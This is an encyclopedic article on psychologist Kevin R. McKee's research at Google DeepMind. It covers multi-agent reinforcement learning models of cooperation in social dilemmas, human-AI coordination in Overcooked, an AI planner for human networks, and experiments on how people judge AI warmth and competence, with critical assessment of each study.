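# Kevin R. McKee: psychology training and research at Google DeepMind

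## Psychology training and the move to DeepMind, 2017–2018

Kevin R. McKee is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and came to the field from psychology and neuroscience. He leads evaluations for the laboratory's AI for Education team, according to his speaker biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference.

In the DeepMind interview *Advocating for the LGBTQ+ community in AI research*, McKee recalls rereading Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, stories that explore the psychology of fictional robots, and trying to run controlled psychology experiments as school science projects. He credits those experiments with leading him to study psychology and neuroscience and eventually to DeepMind, which he joined in 2017. He had worked only in the United States until then, and moved to London for the job. DeepMind, the ASU+GSV Summit and the In AI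 We Trust? podcast's biography, *Kevin McKee (DeepMind)*, do not give a degree, a university or an earlier research post.

Readers could easily fill that gap by mistake with the degrees of a namesake, Kevin L. McKee, who also builds AI agents and draws on neuroscience. His *resume 2026* (K. L. McKee, 2026) lists a bachelor's degree in psychology from 2012 and a doctorate in statistical genetics from 2020, both from Virginia Commonwealth University. He has worked at the Astera Institute since 2022, according to *Research*, a page on the same website.

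### Cooperation research at DeepMind in 2017

McKee first published on cooperation with colleagues who were using simulated agents to study why self-interested individuals ever work together, a question from the social sciences. An agent here is a computer program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, counted in points. The agent adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) towards actions that earned points. Points that arrive later usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a common setting, a point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

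A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. One standard set of payoffs gives the first player these points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
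| First player defects | 4 | 1 |

In the table, defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists distinguish two motives for defecting, both present in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed is wanting 4 rather than 3, and fear is wanting 1 rather than 0.

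A table like this treats cooperation as a single choice. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected that people in real dilemmas cooperate or defect through long courses of action, which they have to learn how to carry out. They built two small video games that keep the incentives of a social dilemma but leave the agents to discover what cooperating and defecting consist of. Joel Leibo was joint lead author, and Thore Graepel was last author. According to CogX's *Thore Graepel*, Graepel had been at DeepMind since 2015, led its multi-agent research team and had contributed to the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

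In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either can fire a beam at the other, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Firing earns no points directly and only helps an agent get time alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired often when they were scarce. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are close by.

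Leibo and colleagues then checked that these games were dilemmas. They matched policies that had turned out peaceful or aggressive against each other and entered the average scores in a payoff table. When Gathering produced a dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Wolfpack could produce Prisoner's Dilemmas too, so the two games can have the same kind of payoff table. Yet when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This is because defecting is the harder behaviour to learn in Gathering, where aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, where hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. The payoff table doesn't capture that difference, which is the best argument for the more elaborate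 games.

These agents pursued only their own points. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) likened them to "homo economicus", the selfish and rational actor of economic theory. Social psychologists explain differences in how readily people cooperate by factors such as trust, mood and social value orientation, a measure of how someone weighs their own outcomes against those of others. In the earlier technical paper, Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that their simple learners had no internal variables directly corresponding to any of these factors. McKee would later build social value orientation into agents.

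### Inequity aversion, 2018

McKee co-authored two DeepMind papers in 2018. One of them suggests that his early research ranged widely. In *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (Hamrick, Allen and colleagues, 2018), 25 volunteers and several learning agents glued unstable towers of blocks together, and an agent built to reason about relations between blocks outscored the people.

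The other, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), gave the agents of the social dilemma games something like a social motive. It appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ML Anthology's *McKee, Kevin* lists twelve authors, with Edward Hughes first, McKee ninth and Graepel last. In machine learning, the authors listed first have usually done most of the work, so McKee probably joined this project rather than led it.

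These dilemmas are "intertemporal", meaning that selfish behavior brings immediate benefits but does harm later, as when everyone overfishes a shared lake. Selfish learners do badly at them for two reasons. First, a learner that cooperates alone usually loses out, so the group has to start cooperating more or less together. Second, the harm comes so long after the act that learners rarely connect the two through trial and error, a difficulty researchers call temporal credit assignment.

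Hughes and colleagues took their remedy from behavioural economics. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, and wrote the dislike as a formula. For player *i* in a group of *N*, with *r* standing for what each player receives:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i A_i - \beta_i B_i$$

The player starts with its own reward. *A* is the average amount by which the other *N* − 1 players are ahead, counting zero for anyone who is not ahead, so the α term penalizes having less. *B* is the average amount by which they are behind, counted the same way, so the β term penalizes having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt, but call both comparisons reductionist. Fehr and Schmidt expected α to exceed β, meaning that people mind falling behind more than pulling ahead, though the evidence is mixed. The DeepMind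 team tried a range of values and got its strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one of five agents with those settings has collected 4 apples, while the others have 10, 4, 4 and 0. One agent is 6 ahead of it, so envy subtracts 5/4 × 6 = 7.5 from its reward. Another is 4 behind, so guilt subtracts 0.05/4 × 4 = 0.05. Its reward is 4 − 7.5 − 0.05 = −3.55, which is negative almost entirely because one other agent has more apples.

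Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula for games that end after a single round of choices. In a game that unfolds step by step, two agents seldom eat at the same instant, so a raw comparison would make whoever had just eaten look rich for one step, even in a perfectly equal group. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

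At each step *t*, an agent's total *e* is multiplied by γλ (the discount factor times a second setting), and any new reward is added. The α and β penalties apply to the gaps between these totals, which every agent can observe.

Because the total fades gradually, a small β also has a larger effect than it seems to. Suppose γλ is 0.9, and a guilty agent eats one apple while the other four eat nothing. On that step it receives 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. On the next it loses 0.045, then 0.0405, and so on, as long as the others still eat nothing. The deductions add up to 0.5, half the value of the apple. They begin as soon as the agent eats, long before any damage to the group appears, which is why Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system".

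#### Cleanup and Harvest

The team tested this in two five-player games. In both, apples are worth one point each, and every agent has a beam that fines another player. A successful fine takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which someone has to make a personal sacrifice to provide what everyone shares. Apples grow in a field, and waste steadily builds up in a separate body of water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples appear, and beyond a certain level none appear at all. Each round starts just past that level, so someone must leave the field to clean the water. Cleaning earns nothing, and those who stay in the field get to the new apples first.

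Harvest is a commons problem in which agents are tempted to take too many apples. At each step, an apple has a 0.5 per cent chance of regrowing in an empty spot with one apple nearby, 2 per cent with two, and 5 per cent with three or more. With none nearby, it never regrows, so a stripped patch stays empty until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The group benefits when agents pick from dense patches and leave sparse ones alone, but each agent has an incentive to take the apples before others do.

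The selfish agents that the team trained as a baseline did not reach a good collective outcome in either game. Each kind of aversion improved the collective outcome in one of the two games.

In Cleanup, when all five agents were guilty, two of them settled into cleaning large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose well above the baseline. A guilty agent that is ahead of the others quickly learns by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to shrink its penalty, since cleaning produces apples for them to eat. Envy brought no such gain, because an envious agent can fine free-riders, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to them.

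In Harvest the roles were reversed. Guilt in all five agents helped only a little, because Harvest requires restraint and the gap between one agent and the rest fluctuates with where the apples happen to be. Envy helped a great deal, even when only one agent in five had it. With α = 5, an agent that trails a single neighbour by 10 points loses 12.5 points on that step alone. If it fires the beam at the neighbour, it loses 1 point, plus a little from envy of the three bystanders it now trails, but it closes the gap. The greedy neighbour loses 50 points at the moment of overharvesting, when a learning agent can best connect the loss with the act.

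Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delivering the same penalties late. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and in Harvest the policing worked only when the envy coincided with the overconsumption. This is the most persuasive experiment in the paper because it changes only the timing. If the penalties had worked simply by making selfishness less rewarding overall, a delay should have mattered much less.

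In Harvest, the agents ate more apples and ate them more sustainably, but fines destroyed a huge share of the points they earned. Hughes and colleagues compare this waste to what people do in laboratory games with punishment. Cleanup avoided those losses, but guilt worked there only when a large part of the group had it, because guilty agents are easy to exploit.

It is harder to judge how far the results apply to human cooperation, because no people played Cleanup or Harvest in the study. The link to human behaviour comes from simpler games modelled on the Dictator game, a laboratory exercise in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. In the simulated versions, an agent could press a button to hand over its own apples, give the other player extra ones, or take the other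 player's away. Selfish agents had no reason to press it. Guilty agents gave apples away even when they lost some of their own, and envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples for no material gain. Both patterns resemble things people do, but they follow almost directly from the formula, so they are more a check that the model behaves as intended than independent evidence about people.

The team also chose the values of α and β that worked best in the games, without measuring them in people. The experiments show that a dislike of inequality can be enough for learning agents to cooperate, but they do not establish that the same dislike sustains cooperation in human groups. Hughes and colleagues list further limits. Their agents react to outcomes after they happen instead of predicting them, which causes problems in environments with a lot of chance. The researchers also had to set by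 hand how many agents in each group were averse to inequality, and this choice affected whether the group cooperated at all.

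## Cooperation in simulated and human groups, 2019–2023

McKee next studied how the mix of social motives within a group affects cooperation. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee and colleagues trained populations whose members cared about others to different degrees, and compared them with populations whose members all cared to the same degree. McKee was first author, with Ian Gemp, Brian McWilliams, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo.

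The idea came from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. They held that people respond to a game's payoffs as they personally value them, not as the rules state them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table above, if the first player cares only about the other player's points, cooperating is worth 3 or 4 to the first player and defecting is worth 0 or 1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

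### Social value orientation as an angle

Social value orientation puts such preferences on a single scale. Draw a graph with an agent's own reward along the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others up the vertical axis. A line from the origin to the group's current position makes an angle with the horizontal:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{\text{others}}}{r_i}\right)$$

At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° it has as much as the average of the others, and at 90° it has nothing while they have something. Each agent has a target angle, its social value orientation, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

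$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert$$

The weight *w* sets how much the preference counts. As in the inequity study, the researchers compared running totals that fade over time.

In the earlier example, an agent has 4 apples and its four neighbours have 10, 4, 4 and 0. The neighbours average 4.5, so the angle is arctan(4.5/4), or about 48.4°. An agent with a target of 45° is 3.4° off and loses almost nothing. An altruist with a target of 90° is 41.6° off, and can close the gap by eating less or by helping the others to eat more. McKee and colleagues do not state the unit they used for the gap. With the weight of 0.1 that they used in Cleanup, the altruist's penalty would be 0.07 if the gap is measured in radians and 4.2 if it is measured in degrees.

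The same agent lost 7.55 points under the inequity formula, but the angle uses only the others' average, so a neighbour with 10 apples and one with none largely cancel out. The angle also ignores the size of the rewards, so it is 45° for five agents with one apple each and for five agents with a hundred each. A target of 45° therefore gives an equally poor group no extra reason to improve.

### Uniform and mixed populations

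Each population had 30 agents, and the simulator drew five at random for every episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. For each game, the team trained 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, and 80 mixed ones. The mixed populations had average targets between 15° and 75°, with standard deviations of about 6° to 11°.

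The table shows average results after training for the uniform populations and for the mixed populations with the higher averages. Equality runs from 0 (one agent gets all the reward) to 1 (all agents get the same reward).

| Population | Average target | Total reward, HarvestPatch | Equality, HarvestPatch | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
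| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform populations of altruistic agents earned a high total reward, but a few agents collected most of the apples. Every agent had a target of 90°, which it could best meet by going without apples while others ate. They could not all do this at once, so the populations split into many agents that served the group and a few that ate. Because a group total does not show this split, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's reward. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2, respectively.

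These figures do not isolate the effect of diversity. A third of the uniform populations had a target of 0°, while no mixed population averaged below 15°. The two kinds share only one average, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch, though results varied widely, and both kinds failed in Cleanup. The team trained no uniform population at 75°, so the striking Cleanup result may be due as much to the angle as to the mixture. Comparing mixed populations with wider and narrower spreads of targets is a cleaner test. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread raised the median reward a little when the average target was high (p = 0.030). In Cleanup, the team found no clear effect (p = 0.30).

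The study better supports a more modest claim, that the angle changes behaviour in sensible ways. The team took one successful mixed population from each game, watched 100 episodes, and saw habits that nobody had programmed. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvest over more patches. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and set off for the river while apples were still in view.

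### Unequal players and private rewards

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both require an agent to know everyone else's rewards. They also assume that differences in reward reflect differences in behaviour, which is safe only when the players are alike. McKee's players were alike, and the simulator supplied the rewards. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens without these conditions.

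In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in Harvest, where five received 0.5 points per apple and the other five received 1.5. If each agent eats ten apples, a low-reward agent has 5 points while the other nine average 10.6. That puts it at 65°, well past an equal-shares target of 45°, although every agent has behaved identically. The target is meant to promote cooperation, but it gives the low-reward agent a reason to attack, because the agent can reduce its penalty by zapping a high-reward agent, which removes that agent from the game for 25 steps. In the experiment, both types fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them.

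Their main remedy is to rescale each agent's running total between the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, and to compare the rescaled totals. They also give agents with more influence on the game a stronger social motive, and let each agent see only its visible neighbours' totals and pass on what it knows about the rest. With these changes, the difference in time out of the game disappeared and the apples lasted longer. However, rescaling treats an agent that earns a third as much as its neighbour for the same work as that neighbour's equal, so the motive no longer counteracts that kind of inequality. Agents also still read the totals of the neighbours they can see, so the method still needs some private information, though less than before.

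Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, study agents that cannot see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies that prediction to what it sees happening to the others, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. The team fed these estimates into several social preferences, including a version of social value orientation that adds up weighted rewards instead of penalizing an angle. Agents using estimates produced about as much as agents that knew the true rewards in Cleanup, but less in a harvesting game.

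The method also worked fairly well when players were unequal. When two of five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the estimates were wrong for any agent with different tastes, yet they led to a more even division than the true rewards did and left the poorest agent better off. But Mohamed and colleagues still let agents see everyone's observations and actions during training. When agents could see only 15 by 15 squares, as McKee's agents could, inequity aversion written into the reward stopped working, although another way of using the estimates still worked. The objection therefore doesn't overturn the 2020 results, but it makes them a poor guide to groups whose members differ in pay or ability.

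### Reputation in people and agents

McKee's next cooperation study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), used a motive based on who does the cleaning, which group members can see. It also had people play Cleanup. The paper was first posted under another title. McKee and Hughes were joint first authors. McKee managed the project, helped design both the experiment and the agents, and collected the human data with Tina Zhu.

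The team recruited 120 people through University College London's psychology department and sorted them into 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 rounds of about two minutes. Participants earned £15 plus half a penny per point. In the seven identifiable rounds, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the seven anonymous rounds, the other players all looked the same and people saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable rounds and half with the anonymous rounds.

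To check that people faced a real dilemma, the team counted anyone who cleaned for fewer than 76 steps in a round as a defector. When all five players cooperated, they ate 372 apples each on average. A lone defector among four cooperators ate 466, and players in groups where everyone defected ate 110. A lone cooperator among defectors ate 150, more than if they had also defected. Players therefore had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, which makes the human game a milder problem than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

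For the model, the researchers trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in 24 groups of five. Besides points from apples, an agent received a penalty for cleaning more or less than the group average:

$$r_{\text{reputation}} = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}}, 0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c, 0)$$

Here *c* is an agent's recent cleaning and *c̄* is the group's average. The formula resembles inequity aversion, with cleaning in place of apples. The researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more. They interpret the larger penalty as a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the smaller one as a dislike of being exploited. In the anonymous condition, agents received information only about cleaning by others within nine squares.

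| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The people and the agents played with different settings, so each group's scores are best compared between conditions. Identifiability raised the score by 25 per cent for people and by 78 per cent for agents. An increase was to be expected for the agents, because the anonymous condition removed much of the information on which their reputation motive depended.

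The harder test of the model was how groups organised the work. Five players could each look after their own stretch of river or take turns. The model predicted more turn-taking and less territoriality when players were identifiable. Human groups changed in both of these ways, but their turn-taking score rose only from 0.58 to 0.62. The score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if everyone else goes before anyone goes again. It would average about 0.59 if five players went in random order, each equally likely to be next. The agents' score of 0.75 therefore indicates a real rotation, while the people's 0.62 is barely above chance. The people's small rise may simply mean that they shared the trips more evenly.

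In the model, a dislike of cleaning less than one's peers is enough to produce more cleaning and a rotation that nobody programmed. This is a possible mechanism for the human results, but it is less certain that the same motive moved the people. On a seven-point scale, players' concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.03 in identifiable rounds and 1.82 in anonymous ones, which fits the reputation account. But the experiment can't separate reputation from other explanations, because the colours and bars also showed players who was already cleaning and made it easier to aim the game's fines at free-riders.

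Nine of the paper's ten authors, all but McKee, later rewrote it around the same data. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that inequity aversion and social value orientation respond to how rewards are spread, regardless of who receives them, so neither would predict an effect of anonymity. They suggest that groups take turns because turn-taking is easier to discover than keeping to separate territories. A player who sees a cleaner leave the river soon finds fewer apples and can learn to go next, whereas five players wandering at random will almost never stay in five separate territories. They explicitly do not claim that reputation must explain the human results. They write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation, which is too strong, because anonymous groups still earned 80 per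 cent as much as identifiable ones.

### Open problems in cooperative AI

Between these two studies, McKee co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) with Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. They called on AI researchers to treat cooperation as a subject of its own, and to build both agents that can cooperate and tools that help groups of people, machines or both to do so. They organised the research around four needs: agents have to understand what others want and will do, communicate with them, make commitments that others can believe, and have institutions, such as rules and reputation systems, that support cooperation. They also warned that the same abilities could help some parties deceive or coerce others, or collude against outsiders.

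### An AI planner for human networks

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues built the kind of tool that programme called for. They trained a "social planner", an agent that recommends who should be connected to whom but does not play the game itself. Matthew Botvinick was the last author.

Sixteen people at a time played for real money on a network in which each was linked to some of the others. In every round, a player chose once whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, so a player with five neighbours paid 0.25 to give them 0.50 in total. The planner used the whole network and everyone's latest choice to recommend making or breaking particular links, and players could accept or refuse each recommendation.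 The game lasted 15 rounds, but the players didn't know that, so they could not plan to stop cooperating just before the end.

The team trained the planner on simulated players because training it on live groups would have taken far too long. Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its disposition, the size of its neighbourhood and how many of its neighbours cooperated. The team fitted these players to data from the human comparison groups, which had a network that never changed, random recommendations, or a "cooperative clustering" rule that separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators together. The planner trained for up to 50 million rounds before the team used it with people.

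| Planner | People | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 176 | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 176 | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 | 13 | 77.7% |

Across all the groups, 69.5 per cent of players cooperated in the first round. Only under the trained planner did cooperation grow from there.

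The clustering rule came from Shirado and Christakis's *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020). In their experiment, software agents that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent. The two set-ups differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but clustering may be able to achieve more than the 61.2 per cent in McKee's study.

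#### The strategy the planner learned

The planner nearly always recommended linking two cooperators. It never recommended linking two defectors, and it always advised breaking existing links between them. Early in the game it often recommended links between defectors and cooperators, but later it increasingly advised cutting them. Cooperators ended up in a well-connected core, while defectors moved to the edge, where they had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators.

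Defectors under the trained planner never earned less on average than cooperators, so ostracism can't explain its success. Earlier researchers had largely credited ostracism for the success of changing networks, reasoning that defectors lose their partners and give up defecting once it stops being profitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a tendency to conform probably play a part. Having few neighbours may help too, since a defector with two neighbours gives up only 0.10 a round by starting to cooperate, while one with eight gives up 0.40. In separate simulations, reported in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) found that ostracism reinforced cooperation between two learning agents but was not enough to start it.

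The most convincing part of the study is a set of follow-up experiments with 624 more people. The researchers summarised the planner's apparent strategy in a simple table of probabilities. The chance of advising a cooperator and a defector to break their link, for example, rose from 4.8 per cent in the first round to 72.2 per cent in the last. This "encouragement" planner did about as well as the neural network, so the team had evidently understood what made the network effective. They also tested whether having more links was enough to make groups cooperate. Cooperation declined under a planner that created about as many links but ignored people's choices, and it fell steeply under one that created as many links as possible.

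The participants were paid strangers who finished in under half an hour on average, and the planner had been trained on simulations of people playing the same game. McKee and colleagues raise the possibility of using it in much larger networks, such as online communities, but they did not test this. They also ask who should direct and fund such planners, and propose that people be able to opt out of dealing with them.

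## How people work with AI agents and judge them, 2021–2025

The planner gave its advice from outside the game. In separate work, McKee and other DeepMind researchers had people play with agents as partners and asked which partners they preferred.

Agents that cooperate well with each other often make poor partners for people, a problem that Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) addressed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. The usual way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right. An agent trained by self-play settles on one side and never practises with a partner who chose the other. Training a population of agents together helps less than one might expect, because they tend to adopt the same habits.

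In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had offered a different solution. They recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play with the imitation. This works better than self-play, but collecting the recordings costs money and can raise privacy concerns.

### A varied pool of partners

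Strouse and colleagues replaced the recordings with a pool of artificial partners. They called the method fictitious co-play, and it has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random starting values of their neural networks, but that is enough for them to arrive at different habits.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end. The copies stand in for a beginner, an average player and an expert, and they cost no extra training.
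3. Freeze all 96 copies, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners can't adjust to the new agent, so it has to learn to adjust to them.

The team tested the method in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put tomatoes in a pot, wait for them to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward for each delivery, so unlike players of Cleanup, they gain nothing by acting selfishly, and the only difficulty is coordination.

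The new agent did much worse when it trained without the saved beginners and average players. Paired with a partner that imitated human play, its team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game after training with the full pool, but 4.7 after training with only the 32 experts. With an untrained partner, the same change cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0, though this is less surprising, since the full pool already contained untrained agents. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks helped somewhat when the pool held only experts, but added nothing when it included the beginners and average players.

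The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and kitchens, and after every two games said which of the two partners they preferred. People delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other agent, averaged over five kitchens, and preferred it to each of the others. It got stuck less often and used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

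The comparison with human data was not demanding. The imitation model learned from half of a set of just 25 recorded games, and a richer set might have produced a stronger competing agent. The experiment shows that an agent can become a good partner without human data, but not whether such data would improve it further. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

They also warned that the method would produce poor partners if the game's reward did not match what people wanted from the game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example. In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice and tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner in the pool learns to make onion soup. When a human player who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoils it. The partners in the pool vary in how they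 pursue the goal, but they all share the same one. The method still became a standard point of comparison, for instance in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024).

In the human study, people delivered about as many soups with the agent trained on human recordings as with one trained in a population. They clearly preferred the first agent (p = 0.003), so something other than the number of deliveries mattered to them.

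### The warmth and competence model

McKee was already working with Susan Fiske and Xuechunzi Bai, psychologists at Princeton University, to study how people form impressions of AI. They used the stereotype content model, which Fiske and other psychologists had developed to explain how people stereotype social groups.

According to the model, people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means well and whether the stranger can act on those intentions. The first is a judgment of warmth, which covers traits such as friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and the second is a judgment of competence, which covers traits such as intelligence and skill. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2006) points out that psychologists had been finding these two dimensions for decades under various names, including in people's spontaneous impressions of presidential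 candidates.

The model also predicts that people tend to see those whose interests match their own as warm, their rivals as cold, and those of high status as competent. Fiske and other researchers had extended the model to animals, consumer brands and robots, and in 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had applied it to chatbots. Status is harder to define for a computer program, so McKee, Bai and Fiske proposed that perceived competence also depends on how far a system acts on its own.

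### Nine studies of impressions of AI

In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (2023), McKee, Bai and Fiske tested these ideas on 3,300 people in the United States recruited through the online platforms Prolific and Mechanical Turk. McKee ran the studies, and DeepMind paid for them.

| Study | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Rated whether AI systems and ordinary tools have intentions and a mind |
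| 2 | 30 | Said whether they would thank an AI system or a tool |
| 3 | 30 | Judged someone else who thanked one |
| 4 | 99 | Described familiar AI systems, such as Siri and AlphaGo, in their own words |
| 5 | 113 | Did the same for AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition |
| 6 | 154 | Rated the systems from studies 4 and 5 on numerical scales |
| 7 | 901 | Read about an invented system whose goals did or did not match theirs |
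| 8 | 903 | Read about an invented system that did or did not wait for a prompt |
| 9 | 1,040 | Played a game for money with a trained agent |

The first three studies tested whether people treat AI systems as social actors. Participants attributed more intention to AI systems than to tools with similar uses. They were also more inclined to thank the AI systems, but did not feel more grateful to them.

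A program that matched words against dictionaries classed about 9 per cent of the content of the written descriptions as concerning warmth and 11 per cent as concerning competence. Few other themes came up as often. When people describe social groups, by contrast, they usually give more space to warmth than to competence. The numerical ratings in study 6 varied with the system's role. On a five-point scale, game-playing programs scored 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth, while virtual assistants scored 3.68 and 3.11.

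#### Aligned interests and independence

Studies 7 and 8 tested what causes people's judgments of AI systems. In study 7, some participants read, for example, about a system designed to find it rewarding to help a partner win games, and others read about one designed to beat its opponents. People who thought a system's interests matched their own rated it as warmer. But the descriptions barely changed how well people thought the interests matched, moving the average from 3.15 to 3.31 on a five-point scale. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that matching interests make a system seem warmer.

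The effect was larger in Study 8. Systems that could act without a prompt scored 3.42 for autonomy, against 2.80 for systems that waited for one, and people who saw more autonomy in a system also saw more competence. In a list of highlights, McKee and colleagues describe such systems as operating "independently from human oversight". That description goes beyond the experiment, which varied only whether the system waited for a prompt. A person can still watch and stop a system that starts tasks by itself, and the study did not test how people judge a system that nobody can stop.

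Study 9 gave the strongest evidence for both causes. Participants played two rounds of a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma with an agent. Each player received 10 tokens and chose how many to give away, and every token given became five for the other player:

$$r_i = 10 - c_i + 5c_{-i}$$

Here *c* is the number of tokens a player gives, and −*i* stands for the other player. Each player ends up with 50 tokens if both give everything and 10 if neither gives anything. If one player gives everything and the other gives nothing, the first ends up with no tokens and the second with 60. Each token was worth one cent.

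The researchers trained three agents with the social value orientation component from McKee's earlier work, set at 0°, 45° or 90°. They told participants how closely the agent's rewards matched their own, and checked that participants had understood. Participants first rated the agent before learning what it had chosen, so the differences in warmth came from the description alone. Average warmth was 2.26 for the least aligned agent, 2.80 for the middle one and 3.08 for the most aligned. Agents that acted without a prompt scored 3.68 for competence, against 3.36 for those that needed one. After participants saw how the agent played, its type accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in warmth, up from 9 per cent.

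People also gave more tokens to agents they considered warm. McKee and colleagues write that warmth "predicted" these choices, which is statistically correct but easy to misread, because in both rounds participants rated the agent after deciding how much to give it. Some may have acted on an impression they had already formed, while others may have adjusted their rating to fit their choice.

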